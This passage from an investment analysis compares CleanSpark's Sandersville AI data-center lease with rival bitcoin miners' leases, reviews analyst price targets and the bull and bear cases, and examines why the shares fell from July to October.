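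| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CleanSpark | 20 years | 175 MW | $6.6 billion | $1.89 million | $1.42 million |
| Riot | 20 years | 191 MW | $9.1 billion | $2.38 million | $1.79 million |
| Hut 8 | 15 years | 245 MW | $7.0 billion | $1.90 million | $1.55 million |
| TeraWulf | 10 years | about 200 MW | $3.7 billion | $1.85 million | $1.62 million |

Riot's first-year rent would be about $0.37 million per MW higher than CleanSpark's, but Riot has the better deal only if construction and running costs don't use up the difference. If Riot spent about $14 million per MW on construction, compared with $11 million at the midpoint of CleanSpark's range, the two landlords would earn the same starting yield. They would also earn about the same NOI per MW if Riot had to spend a fifth of its rent on running costs, which CleanSpark's tenant pays under its triple-net lease.

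Hut 8's lease is easier to compare with CleanSpark's because both are triple-net. Hut 8's estimated starting rent is about 9% higher. One possible reason is that Hut 8's direct tenant is a neocloud, while CleanSpark's is a large technology company (reportedly Meta) that can demand lower rent because it is more likely to pay.

TeraWulf expected to keep about 85% of its rent after running costs, or roughly $1.38 million per MW in the first year, slightly less than CleanSpark. But its buildings cost less. At the building cost of $7–8 million per MW that Nazar Khan gave in mid-2025, TeraWulf's starting yield would be 17–20%. Even at $10 million per MW, it would be about 14%, the top of CleanSpark's range before financing costs. TeraWulf probably got the better return on its building, but it had a shorter lease and a weaker direct tenant.

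Investors responded more strongly to the earlier deals than to CleanSpark's. TeraWulf's shares rose by nearly 60% on the day it announced the Fluidstack leases, and Hut 8's rose by about 20% in early trading. CleanSpark's rose by as much as 22% but closed 9% higher.

That doesn't show that CleanSpark signed a worse lease. TeraWulf was one of the first miners to sign a large AI lease backed by a technology giant, so its announcement changed what investors thought was possible. By May 2026, analysts at the research firm Bernstein were citing more than $90 billion of AI data center deals and had named CleanSpark among the miners likely to benefit, according to The Block. Investors had more reason to expect a deal from CleanSpark, so its share price probably already reflected part of the deal's value.

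### The optimists' case

Analysts were more enthusiastic than the market. Kim reports that after the lease, Cantor Fitzgerald raised its target for CleanSpark's shares from $17 to $26 and Needham raised its target from $18 to $23, while B. Riley kept its target at $19. Chardan raised its target from $19 to $21 two weeks later, Griffin (2026) reports in *Cleanspark (NASDAQ:CLSK) Price Target Raised to $21.00*. By September 23, the average target was $23.88, and thirteen of the sixteen firms covering CleanSpark rated it a buy, Garza (2026) reports in *Cleanspark, Inc. (NASDAQ:CLSK) Receives $23.88 Consensus Price Target from Analysts*.

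Optimists mainly argue that the Sandersville lease shows what the rest of CleanSpark's power could earn. A demanding customer studied several of the company's sites, signed a 20-year lease, and then wanted to negotiate over Texas. In their view, if CleanSpark can repeat the lease elsewhere, its power is worth several times what the company paid for it.

But Sandersville was CleanSpark's best site, with live power that Texas lacks and more capacity than the other candidates. Cantor may have used a different method, but the calculation above reaches $26 only if CleanSpark leases all 925 MW on terms as good as Sandersville's and buyers accept a 6% return. Either is possible, but it would be surprising if both happened soon.

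Optimists can also argue that the lease makes CleanSpark safer. From 2028, the company should have a large income that doesn't depend on bitcoin, and lenders should charge it less once the building is open. This argument is stronger because it needs only one project to succeed, but it supports a share price far below $26. If Sandersville opens and CleanSpark signs no more AI leases (the table's first outcome), the shares are worth about $3, or $5 if the convertible notes count at their present value.

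Cantor cut its price target for CleanSpark from $26 to $19 on October 16 but still recommended the shares, Ryder reports. The new target was only $2 above Cantor's target before the lease. CleanSpark had the same lease as in July, so most of the $7 cut must reflect changes in something else, such as financing costs, the outlook for Texas or the price investors will pay for AI landlords.

### The skeptics' case

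CleanSpark started late. Bitcoin miners as a group now earn a third of their revenue from AI (Daodu, 2026, *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI*), while CleanSpark will earn none until late 2027. Its supporters can argue that waiting helped it sign directly with a company that has very strong credit, while some earlier miners had to accept neoclouds as tenants. That is an advantage, but CleanSpark paid more to borrow than Cipher had, and it will compete for its next tenant against companies that have already delivered buildings.

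It also depends on one tenant, whose strong credit is reassuring only once the building opens. Leasing in Texas to the same company would increase this dependence, so it might be worth accepting slightly lower rent from a different tenant there.

CleanSpark's overheads cost about $0.57 a share each year, whether or not it switches off unprofitable mining machines. Supporters can point out that switching them off limits its losses and that revaluing bitcoin uses no cash.

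The objection about unleased Texas power matters most to the valuation. If buyers want an 8% return, valuing the 585 MW in Texas as leased rather than as mining capacity adds about $1.1 billion, or $4.40 a share. CFi.CN reports that talks with possible tenants are continuing. That is a good reason not to value Texas at zero, but it doesn't justify adding the full $4.40.

CleanSpark's convertible notes total $7 a share at face value, a heavy burden for a company with a $9.35 share price. The notes are interest-free and the first aren't due for more than three years, but at October's share price holders would want repayment in cash rather than shares.

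The broadest doubt is whether demand for AI computing will last. CleanSpark's 20-year lease at Sandersville gives it good protection there, but the lease doesn't protect the company's other sites. If demand weakened, new tenants would offer lower rent and buyers of data centers would probably want higher returns, and both changes could reduce the value of the power CleanSpark has not leased. Strong demand would have the opposite effect, so investors who agree about Sandersville can still disagree widely about the shares.

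### Why the July gain faded

By August 6, CleanSpark's shares were only 3% above their price before the lease. Neither the quarterly loss nor the Texas audit explains this very well, given the dates.

About 60% of the gain disappeared on July 14 itself, between the day's high and the close. The audit, the quarterly results and the expensive September notes all came later, so they can't explain this drop. Investors may have looked beyond the $6.6 billion headline figure and considered the cost of the building and the slow rise in rent. Some who had bought expecting a lease may also have sold. Hedge funds that own convertible notes may have sold too, because they often sell more shares short as the price rises. The share price alone can't show which of these mattered most.

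The gain then seems to have held for three weeks. On August 5, two days after Governor Abbott ordered the audit, the shares closed slightly above their close on July 14, the day of the lease. They could have risen further in late July and then fallen on news of the audit.

The shares then fell 5.6% on August 6, before CleanSpark published its results. Some investors may have sold because they feared a bad quarter. The reported loss per share was about three times what analysts expected, but the shares still rose about 2% in after-hours trading, to $13.06. Kim says the response was muted because analysts had already revised their views after the lease. The rise also suggests that investors cared more about CleanSpark's comments on Sandersville and Texas than about a loss they knew came largely from bitcoin's price.

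The larger fall came between August 6 and October 15, when the shares lost another 27%, or $3.40, and dropped well below their price before the lease. Bitcoin's price was probably not the main cause. It rose 43% from the end of June to the end of September, and even if it had lost all of that gain by mid-October, CleanSpark's coins would have been worth about as much as they were before the lease.

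The extra interest that CleanSpark pays compared with Cipher over the five-year life of the notes is worth about $0.70 a share today, which accounts for about a fifth of the fall in CleanSpark's share price.

Doubts about Texas could account for much more, since leasing those sites is worth about $4.40 a share in the table. CleanSpark didn't report that exclusivity had expired until November 24, but investors already had reason to expect delays because of the audit. A general loss of enthusiasm for AI landlords could have had the same effect. If buyers wanted 8.5% instead of 8%, the second outcome in the table would fall by about $3.35 a share, almost exactly the actual drop.

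Those two explanations are hard to separate from CleanSpark's share price alone. If shares of other miners with AI leases but no Texas sites fell by a similar amount over the same weeks, higher required returns would be the better explanation, whereas the Texas explanation would be better if those shares held steady. The price also can't show how investors reacted to the end of exclusivity, because October's $9.35 predates both CleanSpark's announcement and bitcoin's fall to about $60,000.
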